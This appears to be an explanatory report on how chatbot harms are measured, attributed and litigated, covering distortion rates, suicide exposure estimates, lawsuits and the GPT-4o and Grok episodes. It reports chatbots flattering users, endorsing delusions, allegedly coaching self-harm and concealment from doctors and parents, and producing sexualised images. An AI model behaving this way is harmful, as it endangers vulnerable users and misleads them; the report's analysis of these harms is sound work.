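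Anthropic's 0.076% is the share of conversations in which the chatbot might mislead someone, while OpenAI's 0.07% is the share of users who seem unwell, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Even converting between conversations and users is difficult, because the result depends on how the severe conversations are spread among users. If everyone had ten conversations a week and the severe ones fell at random, about 0.76% of users would have one each week. If instead a small group had all of the severe conversations, and no other kind, the share would be 0.076%.

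Developers could help with this by counting crisis conversations, requests for clinical help and general emotional use separately, and reporting them in a standard way. McBain and colleagues proposed this in August 2026, according to epocrates, a reference service for doctors.

### How much of the potential became real?

The larger model also checked conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written. It found actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and actual action distortion in 0.018%. In the conversations with actual reality distortion, people cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of beliefs that Claude had endorsed. Some lost money or got into legal trouble, and most still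 held these beliefs when the conversation ended.

The researchers' thematic groups contained about 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, and about 720 conversations showed signs of actual distortion, which suggests that roughly one in ten such cases came true. Dividing 0.048% by 0.076% gives almost two-thirds, but this is not the share of severe cases that came true, because the first figure also includes conversations with only moderate potential.

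Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual distortion are probably too low, because they could see only one conversation at a time and people who send a disastrous message rarely return to tell the chatbot about it. That is a good reason to suspect an undercount, but when cases are this rare, false positives can also inflate the estimate. If the model wrongly flagged three conversations in 10,000, those errors would account for most of the 0.048%. The published margin of error, 0.045% to 0.052%, covers sampling error but not the model's classification errors.

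The check on those mistakes was fairly lenient. It counted the model's rating as a success if it fell within one level of a human's, as more than 95% did, so a conversation that a person rated moderate and the model rated severe would pass. About 6,000 of the 7,200 conversations were rated moderate. If the model had wrongly rated even about 600 moderate conversations as severe, those mistakes would make up more than half of the severe group. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their results as precise rates.

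### Rising, at least among conversations that users rated

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over that year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual distortion also rose in the summer but fell again towards the end of the period.

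The sharp increase came soon after Anthropic released two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to the models, partly because the rate rose over months, whereas a faulty release would have caused a sudden jump. A shift towards more personal subjects explains only part of the increase, since the rate also rose within the riskiest subjects. People may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings.

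A better model can produce such a rise. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 300 of the others are complaints about ordinary mistakes. If a new model stops making those mistakes and the complaints disappear, the total falls to 700 and the worrying share rises from 5% to about 7%, though the number of worrying conversations stays the same.

Users in the study gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and to those in which they had apparently come to believe something false. They rated conversations lower when they regretted what they had done. So developers can't rely on low ratings to reveal that a chatbot is feeding users' delusions.

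Developers also use people's preferences in training, which could make the problem worse. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which scores replies during training, on 360 prompts designed to elicit such behaviour from Claude. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not make the behaviour much more or less common.

### Why counting news stories doesn't work

For most chatbots, the public has no figures like these, only collections of news reports. The number of reports depends on how often conversations go wrong, how many people use the chatbots, and how readily people report problems. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps between a harm and a database entry. Somebody has to notice the harm, connect it to AI, record it and tell someone who will publish it. An editor or a program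 then has to find the report and decide that it qualifies.

Sophie Rottenberg's conversations were discovered only because her best friend asked to see her laptop months after her death. Without that request, her suicide would have had no known connection to AI, and no database of AI harms would have included it.

Mengesha and colleagues looked for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They searched the AI Incident Database, which had 1,460 incidents at the time, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which gathers news automatically and had 9,218.

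| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Harmful events described in those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases in the OECD monitor, without duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 |

Depending on the measure, the problem grew threefold, sixfold, almost tenfold or at least five-thousandfold. The last figure comes almost entirely from two entries, one of which is about OpenAI's own estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. Publishing that estimate made 2025 look thousands of times worse than 2024, so a company that published nothing would have looked much safer.

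The OECD's figures can count one death as several incidents. Its software groups articles about the same event only if they appear within four days of each other, so it can count later coverage of a lawsuit or an anniversary as a new incident.

### From four million conversations to twelve million

Mengesha and colleagues tried to do better by estimating exposure and harm separately. Exposure here was the number of conversations in which an American sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. Harm was the number of those in which the chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it. They calculated both in three steps:

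1. They estimated how many Americans used any chatbot each week. The number rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. They applied OpenAI's 0.15% to every chatbot and every month, which gave the exposure.
3. They multiplied the exposure by a failure rate for ChatGPT's default model: 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
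|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

They call this pattern "mitigating", meaning that more people are exposed but each exposure is less likely to go wrong. The other possible verdicts are "escalating", "concentrating", "receding" and, if the evidence is too weak, "unclassifiable". After allowing for uncertainty, they put the probability of "mitigating" at 58.6%, "unclassifiable" at 31.6% and "escalating" at 9.8%.

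The yearly totals obscure a large rise and fall. Monthly estimates from the same inputs are about 133,000 harmful conversations in January 2024, 600,000 in July 2025 and 126,000 in December 2025. On these numbers, 2025 was by far the worse year, but December 2025 had fewer harmful conversations than January 2024, despite seven times as many users. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a year.

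The 58.6% also needs some care. The formula first gives a chance of about 80% that harm per exposure fell while exposure rose, then moves part of that to "unclassifiable" because the trend might have gone the other way. It treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, although the harm figure is the exposure multiplied by a failure rate. An error in the number of users would therefore change both figures by the same proportion and leave the ratio unchanged. The failure rate remains uncertain, and the formula doesn't model it directly.

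The same method gives a much firmer answer for self-driving vehicles, where the data are better because American companies must report certain crashes. Reported incidents rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the distance driven rose faster, so incidents per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The verdict "mitigating" got 91%. Mengesha and colleagues could not reach a verdict on AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial firms or on deepfake investment scams, because attackers hide their activity and failed attacks usually go unreported.

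### Failure rates from the hardest cases

The 60%, 20% and 8% come from OpenAI's published results for "challenging" conversations, which it chose because models were likely to get them wrong. OpenAI says error rates on such tests don't represent ordinary traffic, so applying them to every American who mentions suicide to a chatbot almost certainly exaggerates the harm. The tests also counted any reply that fell short of OpenAI's guidelines as a failure, even if it was much less serious than encouraging suicide or failing to discourage it. So neither 2.4 million nor 4 million is a usable estimate of how many conversations went wrong.

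The trend could still be right. If the real failure rates were a tenth of the test rates throughout, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000, and harm per exposure would still have fallen by almost half. The trend's accuracy depends on whether the failure rate fell by the same proportion in ordinary conversations as in the tests.

OpenAI's October 2025 change seems to have made failures less common in conversations about suicide. On OpenAI's automated test of such conversations, the failure rate fell from 23% to 9%, a drop of 61%. OpenAI estimated that the rate fell by 65% in real traffic. Both figures come from OpenAI, but they are based on different conversations.

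The earlier drop in the failure rate, from 60% for GPT-4o to 20% in August, has much weaker support. Together the two drops imply that the October model failed 87% less often than GPT-4o, but OpenAI's clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers on hard suicide conversations. If the clinicians were right and the August version was no better than GPT-4o, harm per exposure would have fallen by only about a fifth over the year, because October to December accounted for a little over a third of the year's exposure. Harmful conversations would then have risen about 2.4 times, not 1.7.

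The conclusion still holds under that test, but only narrowly, and the estimated size of the improvement is not reliable. The estimated growth in exposure is more reliable because it follows mainly from user numbers. But keeping the 0.15% constant means assuming that people were as willing to talk to a chatbot about suicide in January 2024 as in late 2025. If they have become more open since then, as Sharma and colleagues suggest some Claude users may have, exposure grew more than threefold.

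All of this treats ChatGPT as representative of all chatbots, although its share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years. As of May 2026, Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini, the second-largest chatbot. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented personalities, had about 45 million monthly users in 2025 and is popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the best-known suicide cases. OpenAI's updates did not protect Character.AI's users, so their risk could rise even if an average dominated by ChatGPT kept falling.

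## How can one tell whether a chatbot caused the harm?

The worst harms that people blame on chatbots, especially suicide, also happen to people who have never used one. Whether a chatbot caused a death depends on what would have happened to the same person without it. Nobody can observe that, so researchers and courts have to infer it. Researchers usually want to know how many deaths chatbots cause among all their users, while a court has to decide whether a chatbot caused a particular death.

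### How many users would die anyway?

The United States had 48,824 suicides in 2024, or 14.4 for every 100,000 people, according to the CDC's *Suicide and Self-Harm Injury*. In a February 2026 survey, 44% of American adults said they use ChatGPT, which is equivalent to about 117 million people (Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026)). If they die by suicide at the national rate, about 16,800 of them will die this way each year, or 46 a day, even if ChatGPT has no effect on anyone. The real number is probably a little higher, because the national rate includes young children, who very rarely die by suicide.

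Because roughly four in ten adults use ChatGPT, roughly four in ten adults who die by suicide will have been users, even if it played no part in their deaths. Some of them will have told it how they felt. Such a conversation is worth reading, but its existence alone isn't evidence that the chatbot did anything wrong.

Suppose that ChatGPT raises its users' risk of suicide by 1%. That would mean about 170 more deaths a year, too few to detect in the national total. The total fell by 492 between 2023 and 2024, based on figures in Becker's Behavioral Health's *US suicide rate declines 2%*, and chance alone would typically move it by about 220. Other factors also affect the total. KFF's *Suicide Deaths* suggests that the national 988 crisis line and distance from the pandemic may have contributed to the small decline since 2022. So chatbots could have contributed to hundreds of deaths even in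 a year when suicides fell.

National figures can still rule out a very large effect. In 2024, 23% of adults, or about 61 million people, had used ChatGPT. At the national rate, about 8,800 of them would have died by suicide that year. If using ChatGPT had doubled their risk, another 8,800 would have died, and a rise of that size would have been hard to miss. The figures for 2025 and 2026 will be a better test, because far more people were using chatbots by then.

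### Chat logs and case reports

A chat log is the best evidence of what a chatbot told someone. Sam Nelson, 19, died of an accidental overdose in May 2025. His parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT at first refused to advise him about drugs, but began recommending combinations and doses after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024 (CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice*). If the logs confirm this, they would show that a new model changed the advice he got, but not what he would have taken without that advice, since he might have found something similar on a forum.

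Logs also show the order of events. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his family says he had used ChatGPT only occasionally until January, when he asked it whether Stoicism was a cult. They allege that over three months it steered him towards nihilism, and that when he asked it directly about ending his life, 23 days before he died, it alerted nobody. They also say a police investigation found no history of mental illness or family conflict.

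If that is right, it is less likely that he would have died anyway. But a teenager who is becoming depressed may well seek out bleak philosophy, so the conversations could have been a symptom of his state of mind, a cause of it, or both.

Cases like these also become known only because something terrible happened. To learn whether a kind of conversation is dangerous, someone would have to compare it with similar conversations after which the user was fine, and only the developers have those.

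### Simulated conversations

Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to turn case reports into a systematic test. They started with 18 cases, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 extracted what the chatbot had done wrong in each case and what had happened to the user. It then wrote five variations of each case for each of 24 combinations of age, sex and income, for a total of 2,160 scenarios.

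In each scenario, a simulated user became more unwell in stages taken from clinical research. In the suicide scenarios, for example, the user moved from pain and hopelessness, to pain that outweighed any connection with other people, to being capable of an attempt. The replies came from GPT-5, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Google's Gemma 3, and Euryale, a model popular for role play. GPT-5-mini then rated whether each reply made further harm more or less likely. Of about 140,000 replies, it rated 53% as improving the situation, 10% as making no difference and 37% as making it worse. In some high-risk scenarios, certain models made things worse more than 70% of the time.

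The 37% figure averages four very different models over scenarios built from past failures, so it isn't a rate of harm for any real chatbot. GPT-5-mini also rated each reply without seeing the earlier conversation, although the study's premise was that harm builds up over many turns. More fundamentally, the simulated users followed a script and got worse whatever the chatbot replied, so the study can identify bad replies but can't measure whether they make anyone ill. It also assumed that the chatbots in the 18 cases had contributed to the harm, which a causal study would need to test.

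It is still a useful way to search for faults before release. For example, the models tended to do worse with elderly users, who rarely appear in the best-known lawsuits. A developer could follow that up without waiting for proof that anyone had been hurt.

### Experiments with real people

Experiments can show whether a chatbot caused a harm because they assign people to chatbots at random. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on the effect of flattery with about 1,600 people. Some of them talked to a chatbot about a real conflict in their lives, and the chatbot either took their side or didn't. Those whose chatbot took their side became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more.

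So flattery can change what people believe about their own lives within a single conversation. That makes it more plausible that months of agreement could strengthen a delusion, but the participants were mostly healthy people with ordinary quarrels. No ethics committee would approve an experiment that exposed people with early psychosis to months of flattery.

The largest early trial of longer use was a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks, randomly assigning each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The voice versions at first seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text, but this advantage shrank with heavy use.

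Heavier users were lonelier and more dependent at the end of the trial, and many people remember this as the main finding. It doesn't show that heavier use caused these outcomes, because participants chose how much to chat, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Every participant also had ChatGPT, so the trial compared versions of it and couldn't show whether having it is better or worse than not having it.

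A trial of this size is too small to measure the effect on suicide directly. At the national rate, the chance of even one suicide among 1,000 people in four weeks is about 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the risk over a year, researchers would need about 160,000 people with the chatbot and as many without. To detect a 1% increase, they would need more than a billion people in each group, almost as many as use ChatGPT.

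### Medical records

Medical records cover enough people to include rare outcomes. *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness* (Olsen et al., 2026) searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for mentions of chatbots and found 38 patients for whom chatbot use might have been harmful, most often by worsening delusions. The true number is probably higher, since doctors who don't ask about chatbot use may never learn of it. But the study can't establish that chatbots caused the harm, because the notes record what staff suspected and there was no comparison group of similar patients who didn't use chatbots.

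Adding a comparison group wouldn't be enough, because people in crisis may use chatbots more. Suppose that people in crisis die by suicide at a rate of 500 per 100,000 a year, and everyone else at a rate of 10. Suppose also that chatbots have no effect, but that 2% of heavy users are in crisis, compared with 1% of other people. The suicide rate would then be 19.8 per 100,000 among heavy users and 14.9 among the rest. The rate among heavy users would be about a third higher only because more of them were already in crisis.

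Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing people with the same diagnosis, age and recent history, or by looking at what changed when a developer altered its chatbot for everyone at once. They would also need the developers' records of how much each patient used the chatbot. We would learn more about serious harm from a study that linked those records to patients' medical records, with their consent, than from any of the work described so far.

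### From relative risk to a share of deaths

Such a study would normally report a relative risk (RR), which is the risk among people who use the chatbot divided by the risk among comparable people who don't. An RR of 1 means no difference, and an RR of 2 means double the risk. If the difference really is causal, the share of users' deaths that would not have happened without the chatbot is:

attributable fraction = (RR − 1) / RR

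With an RR of 1.5, for example, there are three deaths for every two that would have happened anyway, so the fraction is one third. The last column below applies different values to the 117 million American adults who use ChatGPT.

| Relative risk | Share of users' suicides caused | Extra deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1% | 170 |
| 1.1 | 9% | 1,700 |
| 1.5 | 33% | 8,400 |
| 2 | 50% | 16,800 |

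These are illustrations, since nobody has a reliable estimate of the RR. An average also doesn't show who is at risk. An RR of 1.01 could mean that every user's risk rose by 1%, or that it doubled for one user in a hundred and stayed the same for the rest. In the second case, the chatbot would have caused 1% of suicides among all users but half of those in the vulnerable group.

The formula can also miss deaths to which the chatbot contributed. If a conversation led a man to die in March instead of October, the number of deaths that year would stay the same, so the attributable fraction would be zero. That figure leaves out the seven months his family lost with him, in which he might have got help.

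### What a court has to decide

In a civil case, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not helped cause the harm. Applied to a whole population, "more likely than not" means an attributable fraction above 50%, or a relative risk above 2. Some American courts have used a relative risk of 2 as a benchmark in cases about drugs and chemicals. By that standard, almost any suit over a chatbot would fail if it relied only on the average effect, because an average effect that large would have shown up in the national figures.

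But courts decide individual cases, and they can use evidence that averages leave out, such as the chat log, the person's history and the timing. California courts also ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which it can be even if the person had other serious troubles. A family could therefore win or lose its case regardless of how many suicides chatbots cause overall.

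For the same reason, verdicts are a poor way to count the deaths chatbots cause. Suppose a hundred families each sue over a death, and in each case the evidence suggests a 40% chance that the person would have lived without the chatbot. The chatbot would have caused about 40 of the deaths, but all hundred families should lose. If the chance were 60% in each case, all hundred should win, although about 40 of the people would have died anyway.

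The counterfactual may also differ from the one researchers use, because a claim about defective design compares the chatbot with a safer version of itself. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026, two days after her last dose of medication. Her parents allege that GPT-4o wrote a 25-day plan for coming off it and told her to keep the plan from her doctors. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they argue that OpenAI should have blocked ChatGPT from giving such advice, as it does with reproducing copyrighted text. The question in their case is then whether she would have lived if ChatGPT had refused.

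Causation is easier to trace here than in a suicide. According to the complaint, a test after her death found the drug at a fifth of the lowest effective level, and the medical examiner recorded a sudden death from epilepsy. Such deaths also happen to patients who take their medicine, so it isn't certain that the low level caused hers, but a court could weigh that question much as it would in a case about a pharmacist's mistake. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and pointed out that it has since withdrawn the model.

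One set of conversations can also raise more than one causal question. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates have sued, alleging that ChatGPT fed his belief that she was spying on him. On 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the son's case as a duplicate of the mother's (Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). He reasoned that whether ChatGPT's design caused Adams's death was not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's suicide.

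### The lawsuits so far

The first big chatbot case was Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI, filed after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her claims about the app's design go ahead. Lawyers still disagree about whether that ruling held that the chatbot was a product. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says it did, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. The distinction matters because strict liability for defects applies to products but generally not to services. Character.AI settled with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, so no jury considered whether the chatbot had caused the deaths.

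Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT gave their 16-year-old son information about self-harm, suggested ways to hide what he was doing from them and offered to help him write a suicide note (Outlook India's *From Alleged Murder Plot To Suicides*). OpenAI denies that it is to blame and told the court that, to the extent anything can be called the cause, Raine's own "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT contributed to it (Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*). That argument may be weaker if the logs show that OpenAI could have foreseen such use. OpenAI itself estimates that more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal thinking.

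In early 2026, California's courts brought twelve of these cases together in San Francisco as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Five of the eight cases in the original request concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Coordination lets one judge handle the shared questions, such as how OpenAI designed and tested GPT-4o, but each family will still have to prove what caused its own loss. The Habib case should join the twelve, along with two from people who say ChatGPT drove them into psychosis and who are now recovering, according to their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026).

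States have taken a different legal approach. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. To win on that charge, a state has to show that OpenAI misled the public, which is much easier than proving why a particular person died. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that its age-specific protections are better than most, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

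Oregon went further in November and claimed at least $2.035 billion, partly for negligence. The state based the sum on how many children in Oregon use ChatGPT or could use it, according to a report reposted by Freedom Bunker, *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). That count measures exposure, so to justify damages on that scale, Oregon will have to show how many of those children were harmed, and how badly.

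In the suits over shootings, any harm the chatbot caused came through another person's crime. OpenAI has asked a Florida court to dismiss three suits about a 2025 attack at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT isn't a product and that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In the Tumbler Ridge cases, it argues that it doesn't have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a dangerous patient (Field (2026), in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). Even if OpenAI did have that duty, the families will have to show that a warning would probably have prevented the attack.

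On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the public release of most of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, over OpenAI's objections. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that only practical instructions for making weapons and one person's name will stay hidden. Outside researchers rarely get to read such a full record of a case.

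| Suits against OpenAI | Number | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated cases in San Francisco | 12 when coordinated | ChatGPT contributed to suicides, a killing and severe delusions |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting | 37 by early September, then British Columbia | OpenAI failed to warn the police |
| Florida State University shooting | 3 | ChatGPT helped the gunman |
| American states | 10 | OpenAI misled the public about safety |
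| Private suits of 13 and 14 October | 5 | A suicide, two cases of psychosis, a poisoning plot and misuse of children's data |

The Nelson, Wan and Soelberg suits bring the total to about 70. This is a rough minimum, because journalists report only "dozens" of private suits and lawyers keep filing more. No court appears to have found at trial that ChatGPT caused a death.

A jury could decide that a chatbot harmed a particular person before scientists agree on the average effect. In a California case about social media addiction, jurors found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to one young user, and on 9 June 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, the judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff, regardless of the content it showed. Meta expects to win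 on appeal.

### The people chatbots have helped

Chatbots may also prevent deaths. In *Loneliness and Suicide Mitigation for Students Using GPT3-Enabled Chatbots*, Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 30 of them (3%) said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. These accounts deserve to be taken as seriously as the lawsuits, but they have the same weakness, because nobody knows what those students would have done without the app. The survey also couldn't include anyone who had died.

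The evidence is firmer for chatbots that clinicians design as treatment. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave a chatbot called Therabot to about half of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and put the rest on a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms had improved more in the Therabot group. Some of the difference may have come from getting any attention at all instead of waiting. Staff also watched the conversations for signs of danger, which nobody does for most conversations with ChatGPT, so the result doesn't carry over to general chatbots.

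A death may lead to an inquest, a lawsuit and a news story, but someone who decides to stay alive after talking to a chatbot usually tells no one. Chatbot use before a death can also go undiscovered, as Sophie Rottenberg's nearly did, but the unreported harms and benefits may not cancel out.

A net estimate would have to count both the suicides a chatbot prevents and those it causes. Suppose that ChatGPT prevents 3% of the 16,800 suicides expected each year among its American users but causes new ones equal to 2% of that number. It would then prevent about 500 deaths and cause about 340, a net reduction of about 170. This reduction would be no more likely to show up in the national figures than the 170 extra deaths in the first example.

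In that scenario, more people would die if ChatGPT were withdrawn, but some would also die unnecessarily if it were left as it is and OpenAI could have prevented some of the 340 deaths without losing the benefit. A net benefit would therefore be a good argument against a ban, but a poor defence to a claim that a safer design was available. Similarly, we expect a manufacturer to remove a contaminant from a drug even if the contaminated drug saves more patients than it kills.

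The comparison also depends on what people would do without the chatbot. Someone with no access to care may have no alternative to a mediocre chatbot, while even a fairly good one may be worse for someone who would otherwise have called a friend or a crisis line. An estimate of the net effect would need to separate these groups, because the same reply could help one and harm the other.

Developers could answer part of this question with trials that compare two versions of a safeguard, so that nobody goes without one. They might test whether it is better to interrupt a long conversation about suicide early or to keep the person talking while offering help. Suppose 1 in 200 people who show suicidal signs die by suicide each year. A trial would then need about 300,000 such people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 10% difference in deaths. That would be a large trial in medicine,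 but ChatGPT has more such users than that in a week. It would be harder to get their consent and to find out a year later which of them were still alive.

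## What has it taken for a deployed system to be restricted or withdrawn?

Companies and governments have restricted popular chatbots in response to complaints, lawsuits, public outrage and, in one case, a phone call. None waited for a trial to establish how many people the chatbot had harmed. Some took a day to act and others more than a year, counting from the first dated warning that the company received or could hardly have missed. That warning often came later than the harm itself.

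### GPT-4o: a four-day update and a slow retirement

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had begun rewarding the model for replies that users gave a thumbs up. Together with other changes, this weakened the part of training that had kept flattery in check. Users soon reported that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea and supporting delusions, according to VentureBeat (2025).

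Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the launch that the model was slightly off. But it did well on the standard tests, none of which measured flattery, and users in a small trial liked it, so OpenAI released it. By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, staff could see from user feedback and internal data that they had made a mistake. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

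OpenAI rolled back the update after one weekend of feedback, and nobody had to show that it had injured anyone. But the rollback removed only the extra flattery. OpenAI acknowledges that its staff had been discussing the problem in GPT-4o "for a while". Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update, so the rollback could not have fixed anything in ChatGPT that may have contributed to his death.

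GPT-4o itself lasted much longer. OpenAI removed it in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but many users were attached to the old model and protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Several families had sued over GPT-4o by then, but OpenAI said it was retiring the model because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. So we can't tell from this case how much evidence of harm would have been enough for OpenAI to withdraw it. Those users moved to models that did better on OpenAI's tests, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published anything on how they fared.

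### Character.AI and the under-18s

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI on 22 October 2024, eight months after her son's death. The company added safeguards over the following months, including a separate model for teenagers, but still let them chat with its characters for unlimited time. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and limit them to two hours a day until then. Teenagers could still use the characters to make stories and videos.

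Character.AI made this decision itself, under pressure. More families had sued, the Federal Trade Commission had begun an inquiry into companion chatbots, and a day earlier two senators had introduced a bill to ban them for minors. The company cited news reports and regulators' questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers even if its content filters worked perfectly, but didn't claim that any study had settled the matter.

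No one knows whether the harm fell. The rule works only if the company can tell who is under 18, and some of the teenagers it turned away may have moved to another chatbot.

### Grok's millions of images

In late December 2025, users of X, Musk's social network, began asking Grok's public account to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results for anyone to see. Requests rose sharply on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*).

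There are two main estimates of how many were sexualised. Conger and colleagues, writing for the New York Times, used AI models to classify 525,000 images and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 1.8 million, or 41%, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, classified a random sample of 20,000 and estimated about 3 million, or 65%. CCDH also counted men and children, and anyone in underwear or swimwear, which explains some of the gap. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites a peak of 6,700 images an hour. Both estimates imply a higher rate, since even 1.8 million in nine days averages about 8,300 an hour.

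CCDH's best-known figure, 23,000 sexualised images of children in eleven days, is extrapolated from 101 images in its sample. Sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and even the low end is appalling. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, gives 23,000 as a minimum and calls all of these images child sexual abuse material, but the figure is a central estimate and some of the images may fall outside the legal definition.

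Outsiders had good evidence as early as 5 January, when AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reported that 53% of some 20,000 Grok images showed people in minimal clothing. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X the same day and gave it until 9 January to respond. India and Malaysia were also asking questions. Indonesia blocked Grok altogether on 10 January and Malaysia did so on 11 January, both for a few weeks.

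On 8 January, X limited image generation on its network to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it said that nobody could use Grok's account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Such images then became much less common on X. Grok's account mostly did not respond to requests to show people in bikinis, although it still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

After the new curbs, the standalone Grok app and website still produced sexualised images of people at times, even when the nine Reuters reporters testing the chatbot told it that the subjects did not consent (Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026)). Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29% of the earlier images of children in CCDH's sample were still online on 15 January. In June, an investigation found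 that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women (International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026)).

The formal investigations have been much slower. Ofcom (2026) opened its investigation on 12 January, and in October it had still not decided whether X broke the law. It must issue a provisional decision and give X a full opportunity to respond before any final ruling. This protects companies from hasty judgments but makes the process too slow to stop a two-week surge. Ofcom also could not investigate how people made illegal images in the standalone Grok, because of gaps in how Britain's Online Safety Act covers chatbots.

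Ofcom got some changes by asking for them. According to its October update, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) has stopped people in Britain from making pornography with the standalone Grok and from having sexually explicit conversations with its companion characters.

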